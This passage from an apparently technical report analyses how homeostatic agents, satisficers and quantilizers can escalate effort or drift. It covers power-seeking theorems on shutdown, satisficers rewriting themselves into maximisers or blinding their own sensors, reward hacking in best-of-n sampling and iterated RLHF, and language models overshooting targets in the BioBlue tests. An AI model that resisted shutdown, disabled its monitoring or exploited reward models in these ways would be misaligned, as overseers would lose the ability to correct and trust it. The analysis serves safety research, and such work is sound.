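If adding safeguards carries no penalty, the agent never stops adding them, because each one still gains something, even though all those after the sixth gain only half a millionth in total. If each safeguard carries a penalty of one millionth, the agent adds the sixth, which gains 4.5 millionths, and then stops, because the seventh would gain less than half a millionth.

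The limit on total reward described at the start of the report therefore doesn't limit effort. Even the last small gain below that limit remains worth pursuing unless the objective also penalizes effort.

The penalty for adding a safeguard also has to be large relative to how long the benefit lasts. If the target is worth 1 at every step and a safeguard protects all future steps, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.999 values each safeguard a thousand times more than if it protected a single step, and adds nine. Without discounting or an end date, no one-off penalty is large enough to stop the agent from adding more.

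It is generous to assume that each of these safeguards takes the same amount of resources. Suppose instead that cutting the risk tenfold takes ten times the resources, so that R units leave a risk of 0.5/R. The agent then uses √(0.5/c) units, where c is the penalty for using one unit. That is about 700 units if c is one millionth and 7,000 if c is a hundredth of that.

An agent's other goals can penalise extra effort. Suppose the robot's battery is at its setpoint, its drive for charge is the squared deviation from that setpoint, and each safeguard uses 0.01 units of charge that it cannot replace. The total penalty for n safeguards is then (0.01n)², and the robot stops after three. This penalty is the strongest reason to expect Pihlakas's agent to rest, but it arises only if the safeguards use up something that another goal protects. If the robot can draw free power from a neighbour's supply,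 and none of its goals covers the neighbour, its other goals don't restrain it.

### Agents that accept good enough

An agent can also stop by accepting a level of confidence below certainty. A satisficer takes any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In the safeguards example, a satisficer that needs to be 99.9% sure of meeting the target can stop after three safeguards, even if more are free (derived here).

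Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, agrees that satisficers look attractive. His example agent aims for an expected nine paperclips, so it is enough for it to be 90% sure that it has made ten, and it doesn't need to keep counting them. But if the agent can modify itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its threshold. A maximiser of the same utility can expect to do at least as well as a satisficer, and the satisficer doesn't have to work out the difficult plans before making the change.

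As readers objected, an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it also has no reason to avoid changing, since every option above the threshold is equally acceptable to it. Its behavior then depends largely on how it chooses among acceptable options, which the definition doesn't specify.

BruceyB, a reader of Armstrong's post, found a case in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its target, and Armstrong added it to the post. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse it and get 10, which raises her expectation to exactly 9. An agent that chooses a complete strategy in advance can avoid rewriting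 itself, but only by planning to refuse the 9, as a maximiser would.

Requiring the agent to stay satisfied creates a different problem. According to one reply, an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached that level. It would then receive no evidence that could lower its expectation. For a homeostatic agent, that would mean disabling the sensor that measures its internal state.

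The discussion also covered agents that satisfice several goals at once. One reader thought the argument would fail for these agents, because maximising one goal could ruin the others. Another replied that several goals reduce to one, because the agent can satisfice the smallest surplus over any of its thresholds. This is a stricter test than meeting each threshold on average. If a coin toss decides which of two goals exceeds its threshold by 2 and which falls short by 1, each has an average surplus of 0.5, but the smallest surplus is always −1 (derived here). Still, the reply shows that adding goals doesn't by itself remove the incentive to become a maximiser. The first reader argued more convincingly that an agent with hundreds of goals is less likely to overlook something people care about.

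Armstrong distinguishes satisficers from agents that maximise a utility with an upper limit, which he regards as maximisers already. Most of the homeostatic agents in earlier sections are in the second group, since they learn to maximise a reward that has an upper limit. They can therefore put unlimited effort into making sure they have reached that limit, without first rewriting themselves as maximisers.

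### How learning can remove the stopping point

In the safeguards example, the agent stops because of a fixed cost. Designers can also use a tolerance band, a range around the setpoint in which deviations don't count. If the agent learns either of these from experience, it may never stop, even with a fixed setpoint. (All calculations in this part are derived here.)

Suppose an agent adds a safeguard whenever more than 1% of its readings fall outside the band. The readings follow a bell curve centred on the setpoint with a standard deviation of 1, which each safeguard halves. If the band is fixed at 2 units on either side of the setpoint, 4.6% of readings fall outside it at first. After one safeguard, only 0.006% do, so the agent stops adding them.

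Suppose the agent instead learns what counts as a normal reading by setting the band to twice the recent standard deviation. This makes the alarm suit whatever machine the agent is running on. But each safeguard halves both the spread of the readings and the band, so 4.6% of readings always fall outside it. After ten safeguards, the fluctuations are a thousandth of their original size, and the alarm still goes off about once in every 22 readings.

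This happens because the agent responds to the current band without predicting how the band will change. An agent that predicted these changes would see that better control never reduces the number of alarms. It might then add no safeguards, even when its control was dangerously poor.

A learned cost causes trouble more gradually. If practice lowers the cost of a safeguard by 1% each day, the cost falls tenfold about every 229 days, and the agent adds one more safeguard each time. If each safeguard lowers the cost of the next, whether the agent stops depends on whether the cost falls as fast as the risk. An agent whose cost starts at one millionth and halves with every safeguard stops after nine. If the cost falls tenfold with every safeguard, the gain is always 450,000 times the cost, so the agent never stops.

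A cost estimate can also fall when the true cost has not. Suppose a heating system learns from the number of complaints how much its maintenance checks bother people. If people give up complaining, the estimated cost falls towards zero and the system checks more often. A minimum cost that learning can't lower would prevent this, although someone would have to choose it.

### What retargetability adds

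The argument so far covers agents that weigh benefits against drawbacks. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that covers many other ways of deciding. Their example simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. They assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six ways and count how many assignments make survival more likely than death.

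| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule is a satisficer. A caption in the paper gives it a strict majority of two thirds too, but the paper's figures show two assignments favouring survival and four ties. No row has more assignments favouring death than survival, because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die.

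The general result concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if, for every assignment of utilities that makes it favour A, swapping some of the utilities makes it favour B. If n different swaps do this, and they never produce the same assignment twice, then at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A. This holds for any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided B contains n copies of A. Satisficing is such a rule because the agent only checks which utilities exceed a threshold, but a rule that always chooses death is not, because it ignores the utilities.

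When an agent must keep its options open to reach the larger set of outcomes, Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency towards that set "power-seeking". Shutting down leaves an agent with one future instead of many. By this count, if staying on makes 500 times as many outcomes available, it is the better choice under at least 500 times as many goals as shutting down.

They also expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning agent could not leave the first room, whatever items its designers rewarded. Better explorers can reach swords and keys in other rooms, so designers can redirect them by changing the reward.

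The result does not depend on how hard the agent tries. Averaged over the six assignments, every rule in the table leads to death exactly one third of the time, because shuffling the utilities gives each outcome each utility equally often (derived here). The result therefore holds for a satisficer too, but we can't infer from the theorem how much effort a satisficer will put into staying alive.

The theorem applies less neatly to setpoints than to utilities in general. Suppose an agent ends at one of eleven charge levels, from 0 (off) to 10, and prefers levels closer to its setpoint. Being off is its first choice at only one of the eleven possible setpoints, 0. But most ways of shuffling the agent's preferences produce a ranking that no setpoint could, such as one that places levels 0 and 7 above everything between them. The only other setpoint that gives a shuffled version of the ranking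 for 0 is 10. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent prefers staying on at as many setpoints as it prefers being off, or more, although a direct count gives ten to one (derived here).

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge they have not proved that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. Their results don't apply if the system's decisions are not retargetable, and would be no cause for concern if its goals matched human interests. They describe their claim about advanced trained agents as speculation.

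In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that such theorems support the larger argument about AI disempowering humanity. His main target is an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, but several of his objections apply to both. One is that designers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most of these acts are wrong, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to do one of them.

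This objection is weaker when the setpoint is learned, because the designer chooses only the learning rule and experience supplies the value. But experience doesn't produce every value equally often. A running average drifts in the direction of the disturbances, and we can't infer that direction from the theorem.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the practice of counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. If the agent would treat them all as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If the differences would matter to it, designers could easily make it harmless by giving it access to a Dreamland.

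The theorems also don't establish how much power an agent would seek. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money is useful to almost everyone, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The argument works only if agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

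Pihlakas's case for several goals relies on the same idea and has the same weakness. A person's other values include concern for the bank's customers, but a robot with goals for parts, charge and temperature has no goal that concerns its neighbours.

### Language models that overshot a fixed target

Thorstad argues that language models understand human values well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model that can explain in one reply why a target has limits may still exceed those limits over many actions.

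Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this in *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026) on two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played ten runs of 100 steps in a simple text simulation. In the single-target version, it had to keep an internal level near 100. At each step it chose how much to consume, and then a random change averaging −1 moved the level. Consuming about one unit per step would therefore have been enough (derived here).

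The model could not choose a negative amount, so if the level was too high it could only wait. It earned one point for each unit it consumed. When the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of deviation. It saw these rewards separately, along with the full history of its choices.

Both models mostly succeeded with one target. They had far more trouble with two independent targets, although they could have applied the same strategy to each. Both sometimes drove one level far above its target. The table shows one run by GPT-4o mini.

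| Step | Consumed for the second target | Distance from the first target | Distance from the second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 8 | 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 26 | 20 | −4 | +284 |
| 34 | 30 | +7 | +381 |
| 44 | 75 | +1 | +871 |
| 99 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

From step 31, each time the model consumed anything for the second target, it usually consumed 5 units more than the time before. The second level finished almost 11,000 units too high, while the model kept the first close to its target throughout. In two other runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o mini finished 227 and 131 units too high on one target. One of these runs had gone well for about 40 steps.

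The reward for consumption can't justify this behaviour. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consuming and lost 109,840 for being too high (derived here). The system prompt instructed it to aim for the best rewards, and waiting would have scored far better. Nor was the model consuming more to make sure it reached its target, since every extra unit took it further away. Its behaviour resembles a maximiser's but didn't serve the objective it was given.

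Something similar happened in a test with no setpoint, where the model divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Giving its last ten units to the neglected goal would have earned nearly seven times as much (our calculation). Hinting in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved the results, but some runs still failed.

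Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximisation when uncertain, struggle to keep two objectives apart because training adds objectives together, or drift into unusual internal states during long, repetitive tasks. They did not test these explanations against each other. The steady increases of 5 look most like a model continuing a number sequence. Hiding the history, which the models don't need for this task, would help test this. If the overshooting stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

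The study doesn't report how often each failure occurred. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and affect different targets. That is a good reason to print individual runs, but a count of failed runs would also have been useful. The results show that runaway consumption can happen, but not how common it is, because there were only ten runs per model and the examples were chosen to illustrate failures. Both models are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

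The targets and the models' weights stayed fixed during these runs, but the level that the model steered towards still changed partway through for one of the two targets. The pursued setpoint therefore diverged from the written one within a single conversation. Testing only the first target, or only the early steps, would have missed the problem because the model controlled those well. A better check is to push each level above its target at several points in a long run and see whether the agent waits for it to fall. In the run shown above, GPT-4o mini's level was already 24 units too high at step 10, and two steps later it consumed 5 more.

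## Quantilizers whose reference or cutoff is learned

The definition of a satisficer leaves open how it picks among acceptable options. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* fills this gap with the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better options. Its chance of picking a risky option depends on how often a trusted source would pick it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

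### Choosing at random from the best tenth

A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions, for example everything a person might do in the same situation, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base. With q = 0.1, a designer can approximate this by drawing 1,000 actions from the base, keeping the 100 with the highest expected utility and picking one at random. The agent imitates the base at q = 1 and gets closer to always taking the best action in the base as q approaches 0.

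Let P(a) be the probability of an action under the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction had a total probability of q and now share a probability of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than P(a)/q, and all lower actions get none. So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. If C(a) is the harm that the utility function overlooks, and it is never negative, then

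Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ [P(a)/q] C(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a)C(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If a person causes an accident in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person causes one in at most 1 of every 1,000. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected utility.

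Choosing q is harder. Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 900 achieve nothing, 90 charge its battery at the dock, and 10 charge it slightly faster by tapping a neighbour's supply. Its utility function ignores whose power it uses (derived here).

| q | Achieves nothing | Uses the dock | Taps the neighbour's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
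| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Theft is as frequent as the bound allows in every row. Armstrong identified both mistakes in the table, where q is either so large that it lets in too many mediocre plans or so small that only harmful plans remain. If every high-scoring plan is harmful, no q below 1 helps much. Armstrong also considered sampling from all plans that score within some margin of the best. This excludes useless plans, but if the dock falls just outside the margin, the robot always steals.

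### What the bound assumes

The proof requires that the overlooked effects are never beneficial. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden benefits can reach c, the quantilizer may lose a further (1/q − 1)c. If hidden benefits are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, suppose 90% of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9. The person looks harmless because these effects average to zero. But if the harmful actions also have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer takes only those actions and does 9 units of harm each time (derived here).

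The bound also depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour includes mistakes, and a 0.1-quantilizer may make each of them ten times as often. A very accurate model of one person may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer little to choose from. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

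Carey built quantilizers by training agents to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations, and tested them on three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximise reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers.

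The quantilizers beat the maximisers at the intended task in all three games. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them, and only the 0.01-quantilizer for the hopping robot did substantially better. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The amount of data may be part of the reason. Taking the best 1% of demonstrations left about 38 to imitate for the hopping robot but only about 4 for pinball (derived here).

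### Many decisions in a row

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a robot causes an accident only if it takes three risky shortcuts in a row, and a person takes each one with a probability of 1 in 100. The person has an accident once in a million attempts. A robot that quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.1 may take each shortcut with a probability of 1 in 10, and so have an accident once in a thousand. The bound has loosened from 10 to 10³. (Both calculations in this part are derived here.)

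The robot can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but then it gains much less. If it faces 100 independent decisions whose payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, choosing from the best tenth at every decision yields about 175 in total. Choosing from the best tenth of complete plans yields about 17.5, because the total payoff has a standard deviation of only 10.

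Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for sequential decisions that lies between these two. The designer supplies a reference policy, and every state of the world may carry an unknown, non-negative penalty. All the designer knows is that the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. The quantilal policy, as Kosoy calls it, maximises reward minus η times the worst penalty consistent with that knowledge, where η sets how much penalties matter. Kosoy proved that this is the same as maximising

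average reward − η × the largest value, over all states, of (time the policy spends there ÷ time the reference policy spends there)

where later time counts for less, as in discounting. If the reference policy spends 2% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 10% there, the ratio is 5. The agent doesn't pay separately for each decision, so the bound no longer multiplies with every step. With ordinary discounting, the best such policy needs to know only the current state, though it usually has to choose at random. A computer can find it efficiently if it knows the probability of every transition.

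This fits a homeostatic agent well, because its setpoint can be part of the state. The policy would then never push the setpoint to a level that the reference policy never reaches, because the ratio would be infinite. But the penalties apply to single states, so they would prevent the accident with three shortcuts only if the state recorded how many the robot had just taken.

### A quantilizer with a drifted setpoint

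A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, not how far apart their scores are. This limits the damage from a wrong setpoint. Suppose the base leads to levels of the internal state that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent scores each level by its distance from the setpoint. The right setpoint is 0, but the learned one may have drifted. (All calculations from here to the end of the part on learned cutoffs are derived here.)

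| Learned setpoint | Maximiser that can reach any level | Average for a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.75 |

Hardly any of the base distribution lies above 3, so a setpoint of 3 and a setpoint of 30 produce almost the same ranking. Once the setpoint is outside that distribution's range, further drift doesn't affect the quantilizer, but the maximiser follows the setpoint however far it drifts.

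The first part of the drift still matters. If levels above 1.5 are dangerous, the base reaches them 6.7% of the time and the quantilizer with a drifted setpoint reaches them 67% of the time, again the full factor of 10.

The protection also disappears if the effects of the agent's actions accumulate. Suppose each action changes the level by an amount drawn from the same normal distribution, instead of setting the level directly. A 0.1-quantilizer with a setpoint of 30 then climbs by about 1.75 per step and arrives after 17 steps. If it instead quantilizes over complete 17-step plans, its final level averages only 7.2. A designer who uses quantilization to contain drift therefore has to apply it to whole plans or to the final level, not to each small adjustment.

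### A base learned from the agent's own choices

Data about human behaviour are expensive, and an agent produces records of its own behaviour for free. It may seem reasonable to use these as the next base, particularly if nothing has gone wrong so far. But the agent's choices already come from the top tenth of the original base, so the top tenth of those choices is the top hundredth of the original. For a setpoint of 30:

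| Round at q = 0.1 | Share of the original base still in use | Average level | Harm bound relative to the original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 2 | 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

With a setpoint of 3, the average after three rounds is 2.99, so the size of the drift matters again. In each round the agent obeys the bound relative to its current base, so an observer who checked only the latest round would always find a cautious agent. Similarly, the drive stays small when a setpoint drifts together with the state.

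The climb in the table slows down because the original base contains few extreme outcomes. Reaching an average of 30 would take nearly 200 rounds. The climb is much faster if the agent fits a model to its choices and the model restores the variety that selection removed. For example, if the agent replaces its base each round with a normal distribution around its latest average, again with a standard deviation of 1, the average rises by 1.75 per round and comes close to 30 after 17 rounds. The model also gives some weight to outcomes that the original base almost never produced, so no finite bound relative to the original base holds after even the first refitting.

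A learned base also weakens one of the arguments for quantilizers. MIRI's announcement suggests that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. If the base does it once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000. After three rounds of learning from its own choices, that limit rises to once in 10. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

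Mixing the original base back in helps, but it takes a lot. If the original makes up a share w of every new base, a bound of B in one round becomes

(w + (1 − w)B)/q

in the next. With half of each base coming from the original and q = 0.1, the bound goes from 10 to 55 to 280. It settles only if the agent's own choices make up less than a fraction q of the base. At w = 0.95, it levels off at 19.

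### A learned cutoff

Lowering q has the same effect as repeating the selection, so three rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.001. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance seems to improve as the designer lowers the cutoff, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An agent that sets q by its own score will always lower it, because the best hundredth of the base never scores worse than the best tenth. If it starts at 0.1 and halves q after each success, ten successes loosen the bound, 1/q, from 10 to 10,240.

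A more careful agent could estimate the base's average harm, k, and choose the q with the best guarantee, which is the average utility of the top fraction q minus k/q. If utility is the level reached and the base is normal as before, q = 0.1 is best when k is about 0.047, and q = 0.01 is best when k is about 0.0034.

But rare harms are difficult to estimate from experience. An accident that does 47 units of harm and happens once in 1,000 decisions gives k = 0.047. An agent that watches 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of seeing no accident, in which case it would estimate k as zero and lower q as far as it could.

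A learned cutoff can work if it is learned from measurements of the real objective. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model, trained to predict people's judgements, picks the one it scores highest. They proved that, as n rises, the true quality of the chosen response has at most one turning point, and typically it improves and then declines. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the peak using responses that have both a reward-model score and a true score.

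In a simulation where the two scores disagreed only for the top 5% of responses, tuning a softer form of selection this way raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The equivalent for a homeostatic agent would be to measure occasionally, from outside, whether its condition is good, since its drive can't show whether it is.

### Selection in language-model training

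Best-of-n is close to quantilization with q = 1/n. It makes no response more than n times as likely than before, so the bound on harm is the same. With standard normal scores, the best of 10 samples averages 1.54, compared with 1.75 for a 0.1-quantilizer (derived here), which is consistent with quantilizers making the best use of a given bound.

The limit becomes very loose at the values of n that developers can practically use. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 samples per question. They also tested a penalty for unusual responses. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a large prediction error lowers a response's score.

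| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 responses gave only a tenth of the accuracy achieved by choosing from fewer responses. On the last two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best with 512 samples. Part of the penalty's success is surprising because it was trained only on GSM8K questions, but the pattern fits Armstrong's warning about scores that are high only for bad options.

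Developers can also train a model to reproduce its own best-of-n responses, and then sample from the new model. If the training is perfect, three rounds of best-of-10 give exactly the same results as best-of-1,000 (derived here). That exceeds the 512 samples at which Yu and colleagues measured their largest losses, even though each round selects from only 10 responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback on a small model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Each round, they collected new judgements and retrained the smaller reward model. The most reliable method was to restart from the original model each time and train the reward model on all the judgements so far. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the model moved further and further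 from the original. It over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept receiving new data. Restarting discards the model's progress, but it also prevents each round from starting with the previous round's mistakes.

### Penalties relative to a moving reference

Most developers limit selection with a penalty instead of a cutoff. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the model makes its outputs than a reference model does. This penalises the average departure and puts no cap on any single action. For instance, a model can raise a one-in-a-million action to one in ten at a divergence of only 1.06. A 0.1-quantilizer can have a divergence of 2.3, yet it never makes that action more likely than one in 100,000. (The calculations in this paragraph and the next are derived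 here.)

The size of a setpoint error also matters under the penalty, because the result depends on the reward itself and not just its ranking. With the same normal base, a squared drive and β = 1, a setpoint of 3 gives an average level of 2, and a setpoint of 30 gives 20. If the designer repeats the training with each trained model as the new reference, the average for a setpoint of 30 reaches 25.7 after three rounds in total.

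Some developers reset the reference during training. ProRL, a 2025 training method, periodically replaces it with a recent copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward. Other methods move the reference continually. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the comparison runs penalise departures only from the model that produced the latest batch of responses, which limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the original model. Without this penalty, errors increased during training when the model received its reward only at the end of a task.

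*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes such resets in a long training run. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions, and reset the reference when scores on held-out questions fell or stopped improving. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. The finished model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the original on mathematics and 54.8 points higher on puzzles. Despite the resets, the model began repeating its answers without stopping in the third stage, and the team added a penalty for that. Throughout training, programs checked the model's answers to determine the rewards, so the standard of success didn't change when the reference did.

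Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets with a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit. They showed that if training reaches the optimum each time, i rounds with resets end at the same model as a single round with the penalty weight β/i. So in theory resetting is just a gradual way of weakening the penalty. In practice it did better. On a summarisation task, a stronger reward model judged the outputs against reference summaries:

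| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Weakening a fixed penalty did not match these results. Ackermann and colleagues think long training between resets moves the model into regions where small changes to it barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two others.

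These results suggest that a moving reference is not always more dangerous. But the runs used a limited number of resets, and the reward model did not change between them. A quantilizer that learns from its own choices can keep updating its reference indefinitely. If its setpoint is also drifting, each new reference distribution brings more of the actions favored by the drifted setpoint within reach.

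## Ways to limit setpoint learning and what each costs

A quantilizer can limit the harm from a wrong setpoint, but it does not correct the setpoint. Designers can also restrict what a setpoint learns from, hand control of it to something outside the agent, or give the agent a kind of goal that makes a wrong setpoint matter less. Most of these remedies give up some of the adaptability that made a learned setpoint attractive. (All worked examples in this section are derived here unless the text credits a source.)

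### Bounds and anchors

Khan's simulated animals had an energy setpoint that could move only between 0.5 and 1.0, with an anchor at 0.7. Such bounds stop drift and escalation at a known place and limit tampering. Suppose an agent has an energy level of 0.2 and a setpoint of 0.7. Lowering the setpoint to 0.5 removes 0.2 of the agent's drive, and only food can remove the remaining 0.3. But if the reward is calculated from the current setpoint at each step, an agent whose energy level follows its setpoint from 0.5 to 1.0 and back still earns a reward of 1.0 per trip, and it can repeat the trip without limit.

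An anchor resists justified changes as well as drift. Suppose the anchor is at 10 and a reliable signal indicates that the setpoint should be 14. The setpoint settles at about 13.6 if the signal has ten times the anchor's weight, but at 12 if their weights are equal.

Someone also has to choose the bounds and the anchor, so part of the specification problem remains. A range of safe levels is usually easier to specify than the best level, but a ceiling that is too low leaves the agent with too little of the regulated resource whenever conditions are unusually harsh.

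Khan measured how much the setpoint varied by its entropy over windows of 1,000 steps. In the world with abrupt changes, this entropy fell from 4.4 to 2.32 bits in the allostatic agents. Khan takes the drop as a sign that the agents found stable settings, but a setpoint stuck at its floor would also vary little. Every agent with a movable setpoint also had the bounds and the anchor, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed to the allostatic agents' longer lives.

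### Signals the agent cannot influence

An agent can't manipulate its setpoint if its actions don't affect the signal that adjusts the setpoint. For example, a heating system could set its fuel reserve from a regional weather forecast. This also breaks the loop in which state and setpoint drift together. Errors in the signal still carry over to the setpoint, so a forecast that is always too warm would leave the reserve too small.

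Such signals are scarce when a system serves people, because, as Carroll and colleagues stress, the system can influence what they want.

Alternatively, the designer can let the setpoint change only between episodes. The ceiling on total reward then holds within each episode, and someone can compare the setpoint with its original value before the next one begins. But the setpoint can still drift from one episode to the next. If a constant push holds the state 0.2 below the setpoint, and the setpoint moves halfway to the average state after each episode, the setpoint falls by 0.1 per episode, or 10 units in 100 episodes.

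An agent that maximises reward only within the current episode gains nothing by influencing the next setpoint. But if the designer selects agents by their total reward over many episodes, selection may favour those that end up with setpoints that are easier to meet.

If a setpoint can change only between runs, it adapts late. In Khan's harshest world, the food supply jumped 14 times in 30,000 steps, and such a setpoint could not have adjusted to any of those jumps during the run. Movable setpoints helped most in this kind of world.

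### Control from outside the agent

Animals can change their goals without relearning how to act. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which rats learned that one lever brought sugary juice and another unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. A standard reinforcement learner would have avoided that lever until it tasted the salt again and found it rewarding.

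Millidge and colleagues explain this with a separate value estimate for each type of reward. Let Vᵢ(x) be the discounted amount of reward type i that the agent expects to collect from situation x onwards, and mᵢ its current need for that type. The overall value is

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

If an agent expects to find 8 units of food and 2 of salt at a place, it values the place at 8 when it needs only food and at 2 when it needs only salt. Its preferences change as soon as its needs do.

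An outside controller could hold a homeostatic agent's setpoints and set each need to the current shortfall, so that the learner never handles a setpoint. The controller alone would then have to stop the agent, because the value estimates count future food as though the need for it never fell. Suppose an agent is 6 units short of energy and can have 6 units now or walk ten steps to a store of 60. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent values the distant store at 20.9 units and sets off for it, although the nearer food would have met its whole need.

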